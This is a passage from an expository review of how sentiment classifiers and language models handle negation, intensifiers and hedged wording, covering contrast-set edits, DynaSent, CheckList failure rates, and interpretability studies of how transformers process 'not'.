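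The team sorted its edits into four types. Pragmatic edits, which rely on what a reader infers beyond the literal words, had the highest break rate. Semantic edits, which change the literal meaning by means other than plain negation, were also among the more difficult. Edits that require knowledge of the world, such as changing "light as a feather" to "light as a brick", had the lowest break rate. The table gives some of the most effective pairs, so its counts are higher than a typical pair's.

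| Type | Original | Edited | Systems wrong on the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | "Russell is terrific" | the same, with "terrific" in quotation marks | 6 of 6 |
| Pragmatic | "I think it's a sweet film." | "I think it's a film." | 5 of 6 |
| Semantic | a fairy tale that "could have been a family blockbuster" | "should have been" | 5 of 6 |
| Grammatical | "made me laugh harder than any movie" | "made me laugh less than any movie" | 6 of 6 |
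| Grammatical | "has not quite brought it off" | "has quite brought it off" | 4 of 6 |
| Grammatical | "remarkably convincing" | "remarkably unconvincing" | 4 of 6 |

Some of the labels are open to dispute. Mahler and colleagues label "I think it's a film" negative, reasoning that a reviewer with something good to say would have said it, but other readers might call it neutral. They label "should have been a family blockbuster" positive, though it could also express disappointment. The contest organisers treated each team's labels as correct, so a system could fail a pair by labelling an ambiguous sentence differently from the team.

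The break rate made two of the systems look more robust than they were. They sometimes answered "neutral", which was never correct, and so got both sentences of some pairs wrong. Such double errors do not count as breaks, but consistency would have counted them as failures. Mahler and colleagues did not test whether the differences between edit types were statistically significant, partly because they doubted that their examples were representative, so the ranking of the types is only suggestive.

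*Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, 2017), by a second team in the contest, reports similar weaknesses. The team added "hardly" to a sentence that called the film *Munich* "more measured and classy" than its director's action films. Most systems labelled the original positive, but only about half labelled the edited version negative. VADER treats "hardly" as a mild downtoner, and some of the trained systems evidently did little better. The team also changed "is a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" to "could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation". Almost all the systems labelled the original correctly but missed the criticism in the edited version. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil warn that other people might not share all their judgements.

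### DynaSent and the problem of a model in the loop

Potts, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DynaSent*, dealt with disputed labels by having five people judge every sentence. The dataset contains 121,634 English sentences, collected in two rounds. The first round used real sentences from Yelp reviews, many of them chosen because a RoBERTa classifier's prediction clashed with the review's star rating. The researchers then trained a second classifier with the first round's data added. In the second round, paid workers tried to write sentences that this classifier would get wrong and other people would get right. They usually started from a real sentence and edited it, either slightly or heavily.

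The workers succeeded about 19% of the time. One sentence that worked was "This concept is really cool in name only." The classifier labeled it positive, while three of the five judges chose negative, one mixed and one neutral. Another common tactic was to attribute an opinion to other people and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong".

The classifier had an F1 score of 33.3 on the second round's test set. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of each category that it finds, and a perfect score is 100. Potts and colleagues selected the test sentences to put this classifier at chance level, so the 33.3 is a result of how they built the test. It is more useful to compare the best model they had trained by publication, which scored 70.8 on the second round, with human judges, whose score they conservatively put at about 90.

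Gardner and colleagues advise against writing edits while looking at a model's answers, because the resulting test will reflect that model's quirks. The DynaSent results show this effect. The older RoBERTa classifier, which was used to find sentences for the first round, scored 33.3 on that round's test set and 56.8 on the second round's. The newer classifier scored 81.4 on the first and 33.3 on the second. Each classifier did worse on the sentences that people chose to defeat it. Such benchmarks are useful for comparing later models with each other and with people, but they exaggerate the weaknesses of the model used to build them.

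DynaSent also scores only the edited sentence, so it doesn't measure how the output changed from the original. Because workers could make any edit, its single F1 score combines errors on negation, mixed opinions, sarcasm and much else.

### Edits that reverse the sentiment

CheckList separates these causes by testing one kind of wording at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues use three types of test. Invariance tests use the edits already described that should leave the prediction unchanged, and directional expectation tests use those that should move it in a known direction. Minimum functionality tests are sets of simple sentences with known labels, usually generated from a template. For example, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food."

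The negation tests are minimum functionality tests, so they don't pair each sentence with an unnegated original. The comparison is instead the first row of the table, which gives the failure rates on equally simple sentences without a negation. The three commercial services are those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon as of November 2019, and a repeat in April 2020 gave similar results. All figures are percentages of sentences mislabeled.

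| Test sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
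| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

All five systems classified most of the plain sentences correctly, so the errors in the lower rows come mainly from the negation. Errors were much more common when the negator came after the sentiment word or several words before it. RoBERTa did far better than BERT on three of the four negation tests, although it was only two points more accurate on ordinary sentences, so accuracy on ordinary sentences is a poor guide to how well a system handles negation.

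Some systems came closer to passing than the table shows. The last three rows require a specific label or pair of labels, so a system that moved from "positive" to "neutral" on the Tuesday sentence would still fail.

Another CheckList test uses negated sentences whose correct label is neutral, such as "This aircraft is not private", but most of the errors on it have nothing to do with "not". BERT failed 98.4% of the time and RoBERTa 95.4%, but they also failed 94.6% and 81.8% of neutral sentences without negation. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained both networks only on positive and negative sentences.

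Barnes and colleagues found almost no effect of the distance between the negator and the sentiment word in real sentences. The two were 2.7 words apart on average in sentences that the classifiers got wrong, and 2.5 in those they got right. This does not contradict CheckList, because people rarely put many words between them. Negations of a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", made up 8% of the incorrectly labelled examples and 3% of the correctly labelled ones. CheckList contains many examples of a difficult but uncommon construction. Its failure rates measure how well a classifier handles that construction, but greatly overstate how often the classifier will go wrong on ordinary reviews.

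Developers can test carefully and still miss such errors. Microsoft's team already had a benchmark for negation when Ribeiro and colleagues invited it to try CheckList on its service. In about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests and found many errors it had not known about. One of its tests used sentences such as "I wish it was good", where the negation is only implied.

### Edits that change only the strength

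There is much less evidence on changes in strength. Ribeiro and colleagues published no sentiment results for intensifiers such as "very" or downtoners such as "somewhat". CheckList's full sentiment suite tests both, according to the list in Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), *Functionality learning through specification instructions*. Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so the omission may mean that the systems did fairly well on these two.

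One of CheckList's intensifier results, a 91.3% failure rate, comes from a reading-comprehension test, not a sentiment test. BERT has to answer who is least worried, given that Anna is worried and Matthew is extremely worried. This requires comparing two people, which a sentiment classifier never has to do.

The closest published sentiment test adds an insult such as "You are lame" to a tweet, and the classifier passes if its score rises by no more than 0.1. A matching test adds praise, such as "You are extraordinary", and the classifier passes if its score falls by no more than 0.1.

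| Added phrase | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Negative | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

When an insult was added to tweets, Google's service raised its sentiment score for about a third of them. BERT's score almost never moved the wrong way, although BERT had failed most of the harder negation tests. RoBERTa's score moved the wrong way in more than 10% of cases. Doing well on edits that reverse the sentiment therefore doesn't guarantee doing well on edits that add to it. However, the pass mark is lenient, and adding an insult is a much bigger change than replacing "very" with "fairly".

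Barnes and colleagues provide some evidence from unedited text. They collected the test sentences that all four of their classifiers got wrong and removed those with faulty labels, which left 836, or 11.7% of the test sentences. They marked negation in 97 of these, amplifiers such as "really" in 79, modality in 38 and reducers such as "kind of" in 13. These counts are not failure rates, because Barnes and colleagues don't report how many sentences with each feature the classifiers got right. The count for reducers may be low only because they are rare.

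Two of the six datasets label "positive" and "strong positive" separately, so a classifier that ignores "incredibly" can get the label wrong. Most of the tests described so far use only two or three labels, which is too few to reveal such errors. This probably explains much of the difference in evidence.

Barnes and colleagues also retrained BERT on 155,019 labeled phrases instead of 8,544 whole sentences. Accuracy on the difficult set rose from 23.9% to 38.6% for sentences with negation and from 13.9% to 31.9% for those with amplifiers, but only from 20% to 22.9% for those with modality. The rise for reducers, from 7.7% to 23.1%, amounts to two more correct sentences out of 13. Some improvement was almost inevitable because the difficult set consists of sentences that the original classifiers got wrong, so the sentence-trained BERT necessarily scored zero on those from its own dataset.

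A few sentences in DynaSent suggest a different error, in which a classifier gives too much weight to softening words. The first-round classifier labelled "Probably a little pricey for lunch" neutral, while four of five people labelled it negative and the fifth labelled it mixed. These examples are too few to tell how common the error is.

### Prompted language models on the same kinds of test

Language models have done much better than the earlier systems on CheckList overall. Luz de Araujo and Roth ran its sentiment suite on GPT-3.5, the smaller chat model Zephyr and five sizes of Google's Flan-T5. They scored each model by taking the harmonic mean of its accuracy on ordinary movie-review sentences and its average pass rate on the suite, so the score is low if either number is low. With a plain instruction to label the sentence, GPT-3.5 scored 93.1. The smallest Flan-T5 scored 72.7, the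 second largest 90.8 and the largest 82.1, so larger models did not always score higher.

GPT-3.5's average pass rate must have been at least 87%, because a lower rate could not produce a harmonic mean of 93.1 even with perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences. But every test counts equally towards the average, so in a suite of 40, for example, a model could fail five tests completely and still average 87.5%. We therefore cannot tell from the combined score whether GPT-3.5 avoided the negation errors that BERT and the commercial services made.

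The researchers also added the expected behaviour to the prompt as dozens of short rules, such as that words like "very" reinforce the sentiment of the words they modify. GPT-3.5's score fell to 89.4, while the middle-sized Flan-T5's rose from 80.2 to 84.0. When prompted to explain its answers, GPT-3.5 sometimes cited a rule that did not apply. It labelled "Do I think this is an Indian airline? Yes" as positive, citing a rule that a "yes" confirms the sentiment of the question, although the question expresses no sentiment.

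Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, tested edits that reverse the sentiment of informal messages. The messages came from WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi, who mix English, Swahili and the local slang Sheng, often within one message. The researchers selected 1,547 messages that two Kenyan annotators had both labelled positive or both labelled negative. GPT-4 wrote three versions of each with the opposite sentiment and chose the best one. The smallest edits changed a single word, as in the pair "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") and "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea").

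Seven models labelled the messages before and after the flip. Some often failed to return a valid label, so Ochieng and colleagues multiplied each model's F1 (here from 0 to 1) by the share of messages it labelled. The last column shows their result divided by that share, which is the F1 on only the messages the model labelled.

| Model | F1 × share labelled, original messages | F1 × share labelled, flipped messages | Share of flipped messages labelled | F1 on labelled flipped messages |
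|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.960 | 0.980 | 100% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.970 | 0.980 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.940 | 0.786 | 99.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.940 | 0.466 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.892 | 0.466 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.910 | 0.441 | 47.4% | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.783 | 0.349 | 37.6% | 0.93 |

Ochieng and colleagues interpret the large drops as a sign that the openly available models are fragile when the sentiment changes. The last column suggests a different interpretation for four of the five. When these models gave a label, it was nearly always the expected one, and the drop came mostly from missing answers. Three models from different developers labelled nearly the same share of the messages, which looks more like a shared technical problem than three separate failures to handle the edits. The unlabelled messages may also have been harder,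 however. Phi-4 is the clearest case of a model giving wrong labels, mainly on messages that the edit had made positive.

The near-perfect scores of the two GPT-4 models should also be treated with caution, because GPT-4 wrote the flipped messages and chose among them, which set the correct labels. Six people rated a sample of 50 and gave an average score of 0.79 out of 1 for whether the sentiment had clearly flipped, while GPT-4 models acting as judges gave 0.98. A GPT-4 model may therefore agree with the intended label of a message that people find unclear. The human raters also gave the messages only 0.68 for naturalness and said that edits from positive to negative were often too harsh, which makes them easier to classify than milder complaints.

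Many of the flips were not minimal edits either. GPT-4 most often changed key words, phrases, tone or emoji, and less often used negation. One flipped version of "Hahaha" was "This is not funny at all", which shares no word with the original. High scores on such messages show that a model can recognise the new sentiment, but not that it would detect a single "not" in an otherwise positive message.

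Neither study settles how the language models of late 2026 respond to minimal edits. Their newest model, Gemma 3, dates from 2025, and both GPT-4 models belong to a family introduced in 2023. Every edit in the WhatsApp test was meant to reverse the sentiment, so its results also don't extend to words such as "fairly" and "might", which should lower a score without changing its sign.

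## What happens inside a model when a negation is added

A classifier that adds up a fixed score for each word cannot capture how "not" changes the meaning of the word after it. Suppose its logit is the sum of these scores, with +2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and n for "not". "Not good" should score lower than "good", which requires a negative n, but "not bad" should score higher than "bad", which requires a positive n. More training data would not help, because no value of n meets both requirements.

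The effect of "not" depends on the word it negates, so the classifier needs to consider both words together. VADER's fixed multiplier is too crude for this, and learning every pair such as "not good" separately takes too many training examples. Researchers therefore looked for networks that could learn a general way to combine "not" with whatever follows it.

### Early networks that combined words

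*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced a network that combines words according to the sentence's grammar. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that it learns. For "not very good", it first combines "very" and "good" into a vector for "very good", then combines "not" with that vector. It gives each word and each combined phrase one of five labels, from very negative to very positive.

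The simplest version combines two vectors b and c like this, where x is b and c joined end to end and W is a table of learned weights:

combined vector = tanh(W x)

Inside the brackets, the two words' contributions are still only added together. They interact only through tanh, which squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. Socher and colleagues added a second term made of products of the numbers in x, so a number in the vector for "not" can multiply a number in the vector for "good". The network combines every pair of vectors with the same learned function, so what it learns from "not good" can also help with "not easy".

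The network also had unusually detailed training data. Three people labelled each of 215,154 phrases from 11,855 film-review sentences, so the network could learn from the sentiment of a phrase with and without a negator. It classified sentences as positive or negative with 85.4% accuracy, up from a previous best of about 80%. Socher and colleagues report that, on a separate set of sentences and their negations, it was the only model to capture the effect of negation accurately for both positive and negative phrases.

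Labelling phrases is expensive, and Qian, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification*, tried to do without it. An LSTM is a network that processes a sentence one word at a time and can predict the sentiment at each step. The researchers gave each negator its own learned table of numbers, T, which converts the prediction without the negator into the prediction expected with it:

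expected prediction with "not" = softmax(T × prediction without "not")

Training penalized the network if its actual prediction was too far from this one. With two labels, the formula reduces to a sigmoid of a + bx, where x is the probability of "positive" without the negator and a and b come from the table. With the invented values a = 0 and b = −2.2, adding "not" would lower the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.11 for "good" but raise it only from 0.05 to 0.47 for "bad". The same negator can therefore make a positive phrase negative but a negative phrase only neutral, as Qian and colleagues intended for "not good" and "not bad".

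The next table gives accuracy on sentences that contain a negator. The full model has similar penalties for other kinds of word, so the middle row isolates the effect of the negation penalty.

| Model | Film reviews, two labels | Film reviews, five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM, run in both directions | 72.0% | 39.8% |
| All penalties except the one for negation | 74.2% | 41.6% |
| All penalties | 78.5% | 44.4% |

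The negation penalty accounts for about four of the 6.5 points gained on two labels. Across all the two-label reviews, the full model gained only 2.8 points, partly because only about 14% of the test sentences contained a negator. However, like VADER's rule, the expected prediction depends only on the negated word's sentiment, not on which word it is.

### A direction for sentiment

BERT and all the language models discussed below are transformers, which have no component designed for negation. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's, and small networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each vector separately. A model that predicts text uses the last token's vector to calculate a logit, or score, for each possible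 next token.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in these vectors. They gave models sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible" and "I thought this movie was horrible", and recorded the vector at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. The result is a direction, and any other token's position along it serves as that token's sentiment value. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, all five methods gave similar directions from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives.

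A direction that matches sentiment may still play no part in the model's output, so the researchers also intervened on it. They took pairs of positive and negative film-review phrases and swapped only the part of the vectors that lies along the direction. In Pythia-1.4b, another small language model, this flipped the sentiment label in 53.5% of cases with the best method, 12% to 17% with the simpler methods, and 0.6% with a random direction. In a larger model, removing the direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% on sentences the model had originally labelled correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the direction matters a great deal, though it doesn't carry all the information about sentiment.

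Tigges and colleagues tracked the sentiment value of the negated word through the layers of GPT-2 small in 27 examples such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". In the first layer, "fail" and "doubt" had negative values. By the tenth, the value had changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method used to find the sentiment direction. The typical size of the change varied more, from 44% to 107%, where 100% appears to mean an equal value of the opposite sign. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sentiment reverses but gives little evidence of how far, and readers' ratings differ from simple reversal in how far they shift. It also compares early and late layers of the same sentence instead of sentences with and without the negator, so some of the change may have other causes.

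A few neurons suggest how the reversal works. One neuron in GPT-2 small activates on "hesitate" only if a negation comes before it. An attention head two layers earlier attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not" but doesn't if it is "always". Another neuron activates on negative words that follow a contraction such as "didn't". These neurons detect combinations of words, which a sum of word scores cannot do. The examples, which Tigges and colleagues call anecdotal, don't show how much of the reversal such neurons cause.

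Word order also matters, because GPT-2, like most language models, calculates each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. In "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the word "wasn't" cannot change the vector at "awful", so the correction has to happen later in the sentence. By then the comma may already hold a summary of the negative clause. Tigges and colleagues found that models store sentiment at punctuation, and that removing the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points. This might make late negators harder to handle, though that is an inference. It also cannot fully explain such errors, because BERT uses the words on both sides and still failed most sentences of this type in CheckList.

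Models also seem to have a more general signal for negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found one by averaging the differences between the vectors of 150 negated sentences and their affirmative counterparts. They then added this average difference to the vectors of new sentences while a model translated them. Across six models and four languages, this added a negation to the translation in 60% to 99% of cases. Subtracting the difference removed an existing negation in 75% to 100% of cases. Using random directions instead usually had no effect. The signal marks that something is negated, but a model must still compute what the negated phrase means.

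### Logits that move without changing the answer

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied that second step. They wrote 162 questions in four templates each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts that differ only by a negator. In one failure they describe, a model completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Each pair comes with two candidate answers, one correct for the plain prompt and one for the negated prompt. For any prompt, let

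D = logit of the negated prompt's answer − logit of the plain prompt's answer

The three measures then follow:

- **Positive accuracy** is the share of plain prompts for which D is below zero.
- **Negative accuracy** is the share of negated prompts for which D is above zero.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of pairs in which D is higher for the negated prompt than for the plain one.

An invented example shows how a model can be sensitive and still wrong.

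| Prompt | Logit of "bird" | Logit of "dog" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An animal that can fly is a" | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| "An animal that cannot fly is a" | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The negation raises D by 4, which cuts the odds in favour of "bird" from 403:1 to 7.4:1. "Bird" still has the higher logit, so the answer is wrong.

All six open models that Zhou and colleagues tested did this on a large share of the pairs. The last column gives negative accuracy after an intervention described below.

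| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

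The logits moved in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs, but the negated answer had the higher logit in only 45% to 58%. The difference between each model's two rates is a lower limit on the share of pairs in which it responded correctly to the negator but still gave the wrong answer. This limit is 38% for Qwen2.5 and 50% for Mistral.

Accuracy near 50% does not by itself show that a model is guessing, because a model that ignored "not" and guessed would also have a sensitivity near 50%. Zhou and colleagues found further evidence against guessing in saved copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of its training. Negative accuracy fell steeply early on, then rose and levelled off. This pattern suggests that the model first learned a bias towards the plain prompt's answer and later overcame part of it.

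Sensitivity depends only on the direction of the shift, whereas accuracy depends on whether the shift is larger than the plain answer's initial lead. A rise of 0.01 in D therefore counts as much towards sensitivity as a rise of 4. The same distinction applies to sentiment labels, where the flip rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a classifier that ignores "not" from one whose logit falls but stays positive, as in the earlier Denver example. These faults probably need different remedies, because a classifier whose logit falls already detects the negation.

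### Two mechanisms and a shortcut

Zhou and colleagues then asked how the models produce the correct part of the response. A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways. It could find words for animals in general and lower the logits of words for amphibians, which they call suppression. Or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly raises the logits of words such as "mammal", which they call construction.

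They examined Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B most closely and found evidence of both. The process has roughly three steps:

1. In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the end of the phrase it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector there whether the prompt contained a negator.
2. In the middle layers, around layer 14 of Llama, other heads carry the meaning of the negated phrase to the last token. When the researchers disabled these heads, negative accuracy dropped sharply.
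3. In later layers, MLPs raise the logits of specific answers. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one component in Llama raised "Windows".

To interpret the second step, the researchers used LogitLens, which converts a component's output into the words whose logits it would raise or lower most. When the negated phrase was "gas", the middle layers raised "solid", and when it was "in Asia", they raised "America". A language model checked the ten most strongly raised words in each of several middle layers. In more than 80% of examples, it found at least one word related to the negated meaning. In more than 30% of examples, it found words for the original meaning among those most strongly lowered.

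Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction contributes more. The two percentages are weaker evidence than they look, since one related word in any layer was enough to count. LogitLens may also be better at revealing what a component promotes than what it suppresses. The researchers found that the words the later components lowered most were mostly impossible to interpret.

Wrong answers seem to come from a competing shortcut from the topic to the words that usually go with it. "Amphibian" often appears near "frog", and some attention heads in the middle and later layers raise "frog" whether or not "not" is present. Zhou and colleagues tested this by blocking the heads' access to most of the prompt from a chosen layer onwards. Negative accuracy rose by 8 to 21 points in all six models (see the table's last column). Positive accuracy had almost reached its normal level by the layer where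 this worked best, so the later heads contributed little on plain prompts.

These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers report the best result over all the layers they tried. The model also still got roughly a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the disabled shortcuts are not the only cause of the errors.

These prompts were all factual completions, not questions about sentiment, so applying the result to "The service in Denver was not good" is an inference. It is plausible because a model asked for a label could have a similar shortcut from "good" to "positive" that competes with its processing of "not". But negation may be easier to handle in sentiment, because "good" has an obvious opposite and "amphibian" does not. Fine-tuning a network on labelled sentiment could also weaken the shortcut. To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat the measurements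 on sentiment pairs, with D replaced by the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive".

### Why confident answers survive a negation

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reported similar failures in newer models. The researchers added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks. One resulting question was "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid would be an acceptable answer. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not limited to small or old models.

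The researchers checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but few people would ask one, and a model might treat the "not" as a typing error. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often models misread negation in ordinary text.

The pattern in the errors is more useful for understanding sentiment scores. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it. When Gemma 3 12B failed, negation still shifted its internal activity in the right direction, but the shift was smaller than in successful cases and too small to change the answer, as in the invented "bird" example. One attention head that helps retrieve the original answer normally gives over a third of its attention to words such as "Spain". Negation reduced this share to 9% when the model changed its answer and to 17% when it did not. When the researchers doubled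 the changes in selected neurons, 41% of the failed answers changed.

A training method that Yoon and colleagues designed around this diagnosis enlarges the shift that the model already makes. It sets the logits that the model should learn for the negated question as

target = plain logits + β × (negated logits − plain logits)

When β is 1, the target is the model's existing output. The method raises β until a different answer leads by a set margin, which is wider if the model was more confident in its original answer. After training on one benchmark, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 85% of cases on the other five, up from 47%. Its accuracy on the plain questions stayed about the same.

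If sentiment labels behave the same way, strong praise would be most likely to keep its positive label after a negation. A classifier might correctly label "not good" as negative and still label "not a masterpiece" as positive, because "masterpiece" starts further from the boundary between positive and negative. The positive label would not always be a mistake, since "not a masterpiece" can be faint praise.

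Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role than Zhou and colleagues do. In their account, the model weakens its retrieval of "Madrid" and promotes a default answer from the same category, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which answer it has to exclude. If the default is the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it. The accounts may differ because the tasks differ. "Not a gas" leaves a small set of alternatives that a model can represent directly, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities with nothing else in common. "Not good" looks closer to the first case, though neither study tested it.

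### Negation inside a word

English also negates with prefixes and suffixes, as in "uninteresting" and "effortless", and models tend to make the opposite error with these words. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, tested GPT-4, Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2 on 2,089 of them. All three labelled the negative words almost perfectly, but Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2 labelled too many neutral words negative, and GPT-4 often labelled positive words neutral.

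A classifier with this bias might be over-sensitive to negative prefixes and label "an unpaved road" negative, although the phrase only describes a surface. The experiment did not measure this directly, because it scored single words instead of comparing "paved" with "unpaved". The models may also have made a reasonable guess, since words with negative prefixes are often negative and the prompt gave no context.

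When Truong and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether words contained a negation, it made 235 errors. About 8% of these involved words with positive sentiment, such as "fearless". The researchers suspect that models were trained on so much sentiment data that they confuse negation with negative sentiment.

In whole sentences, a negative prefix or suffix seems to be a slightly stronger cue than "not". The researchers took film-review sentences containing such words and replaced each word with "not" and its root, so that "uninteresting" became "not interesting". The three models' average accuracy fell slightly. Before the change, it had been higher on negative sentences than on positive ones, as one would expect if the prefix pushes the prediction towards "negative". Most of the sentences contained other clues to the sentiment, so the effect of the replaced word is hard to isolate.

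The difference probably arises because a model can learn the sentiment of "uninteresting" from the many reviews that use the word, as it does with "boring", but has to work out "not interesting" from two separate words. How a model splits the word into tokens appears to matter little. The best tokenizer in the study kept the negative prefix or suffix as a separate piece in only about 75% of words, but Truong and colleagues found that incorrect splits had minimal effect on sentiment analysis. Negation tests that use only "not" will miss this bias, so they should also include neutral words such as "unpaved" and positive ones such as "fearless".

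## Intensifiers, softer wording and hedged rewrites

Writers use "not" to soften criticism as well as to reverse praise. A guest unhappy with the service might call it "not great" instead of "terrible". This is a negated opposite, which denies praise instead of stating the criticism. The guest could also weaken the critical word with a downtoner ("slightly disappointing") or hedge the whole claim ("it might be disappointing", "I think it is disappointing").

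"Not great" and "slightly disappointing" describe a milder fault than "terrible", so they change the sentiment. "Might be disappointing" describes the same fault as "disappointing", but the writer no longer commits to it. One way to tell softer wording from a hedge is to add "or it might be wonderful". "The new menu might be disappointing, or it might be wonderful" makes sense, while "The new menu is slightly disappointing, or it might be wonderful" sounds like a contradiction.

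"Not great" is also vaguer than "slightly disappointing". Taken literally, it rules out only "great" and leaves open everything from "good" to "terrible". Readers usually infer mild criticism, because a satisfied guest would have said something nicer.

"I think" is the hardest of these wordings to classify because it can express either uncertainty or politeness. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, describe hedging as a way to convey how certain a claim is or how committed the speaker is to it. They also cite research in which people hedge to be polite or to show that they are open to correction. A guest who writes "I think it was disappointing" is describing their own experience and may have no doubt about it. The phrase weakens the complaint only if it expresses uncertainty.

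### Why one scale cannot record both

Suppose a sentence has a sentiment s between −1 and 1 and a commitment c between 0 and 1. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them. The numbers below are invented.

| Sentence | Sentiment s | Commitment c | s × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The menu is disappointing" | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| "The menu is slightly disappointing" | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| "The menu might be disappointing" | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

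The last two sentences get the same score, although one states a small fault as a fact and the other mentions a larger fault as a possibility. Changing the formula would only change which sentences share a score, because any formula that varies smoothly with both numbers must give the same result for some different pairs. A classifier could instead ignore commitment and report s alone, but then hedges would have no effect, as when VADER scores "might be good" the same as "good".

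Readers seem to mix the two somewhat, since modals moved both positive and negative words towards neutral in the phrase ratings. If a classifier outputs only one number, it is therefore reasonable for a hedge to move that number modestly towards neutral, but not to change it from negative to positive.

Chen avoided the problem by using two scales. A language model labelled each of 32,625 interview sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and separately as emphatic, hedged or neutral. "There will absolutely be a debt crisis" is negative and emphatic, while "the market might recover" is positive and hedged. For two of the four speakers, months with a larger share of negative sentences also had a larger share of hedged ones. The correlation was 0.875 for the economist Kenneth Rogoff and 0.722 for the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan.

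These correlations rest on only 10 and 12 monthly figures, so their exact size is uncertain. If the pattern is common, a classifier that moves hedged sentences towards neutral would understate negative sentiment most in the most negative months, which matters for anyone who averages sentiment scores over time.

Commitment is hard to measure from individual words. Quensel and colleagues detect hedges with a simple rule based on a list of terms. The rule counts "don't know" as a hedge in a forum post that says "I don't know where I'd be without these sports", which is strong praise. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a list that gives each hedging expression a distribution of perceived confidence instead of one number. That suits words like "perhaps", which readers interpret differently, but the ratings come from a group of language models, not from people.

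### A ladder of rewrites

A researcher can test whether a classifier follows softening step by step by writing several versions of one judgement and checking the order of their scores. The table shows five versions of "The service in Denver was terrible", ordered from most to least negative as a reader would probably rank them. The three classifiers and their scores are invented, and the scores run from −1 to 1.

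| "The service in Denver was …" | How it softens | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | not at all | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| bad | weaker word | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| not great | negated opposite | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| not ideal | negated opposite of a stronger word | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| perhaps not ideal | the same, with a hedge | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

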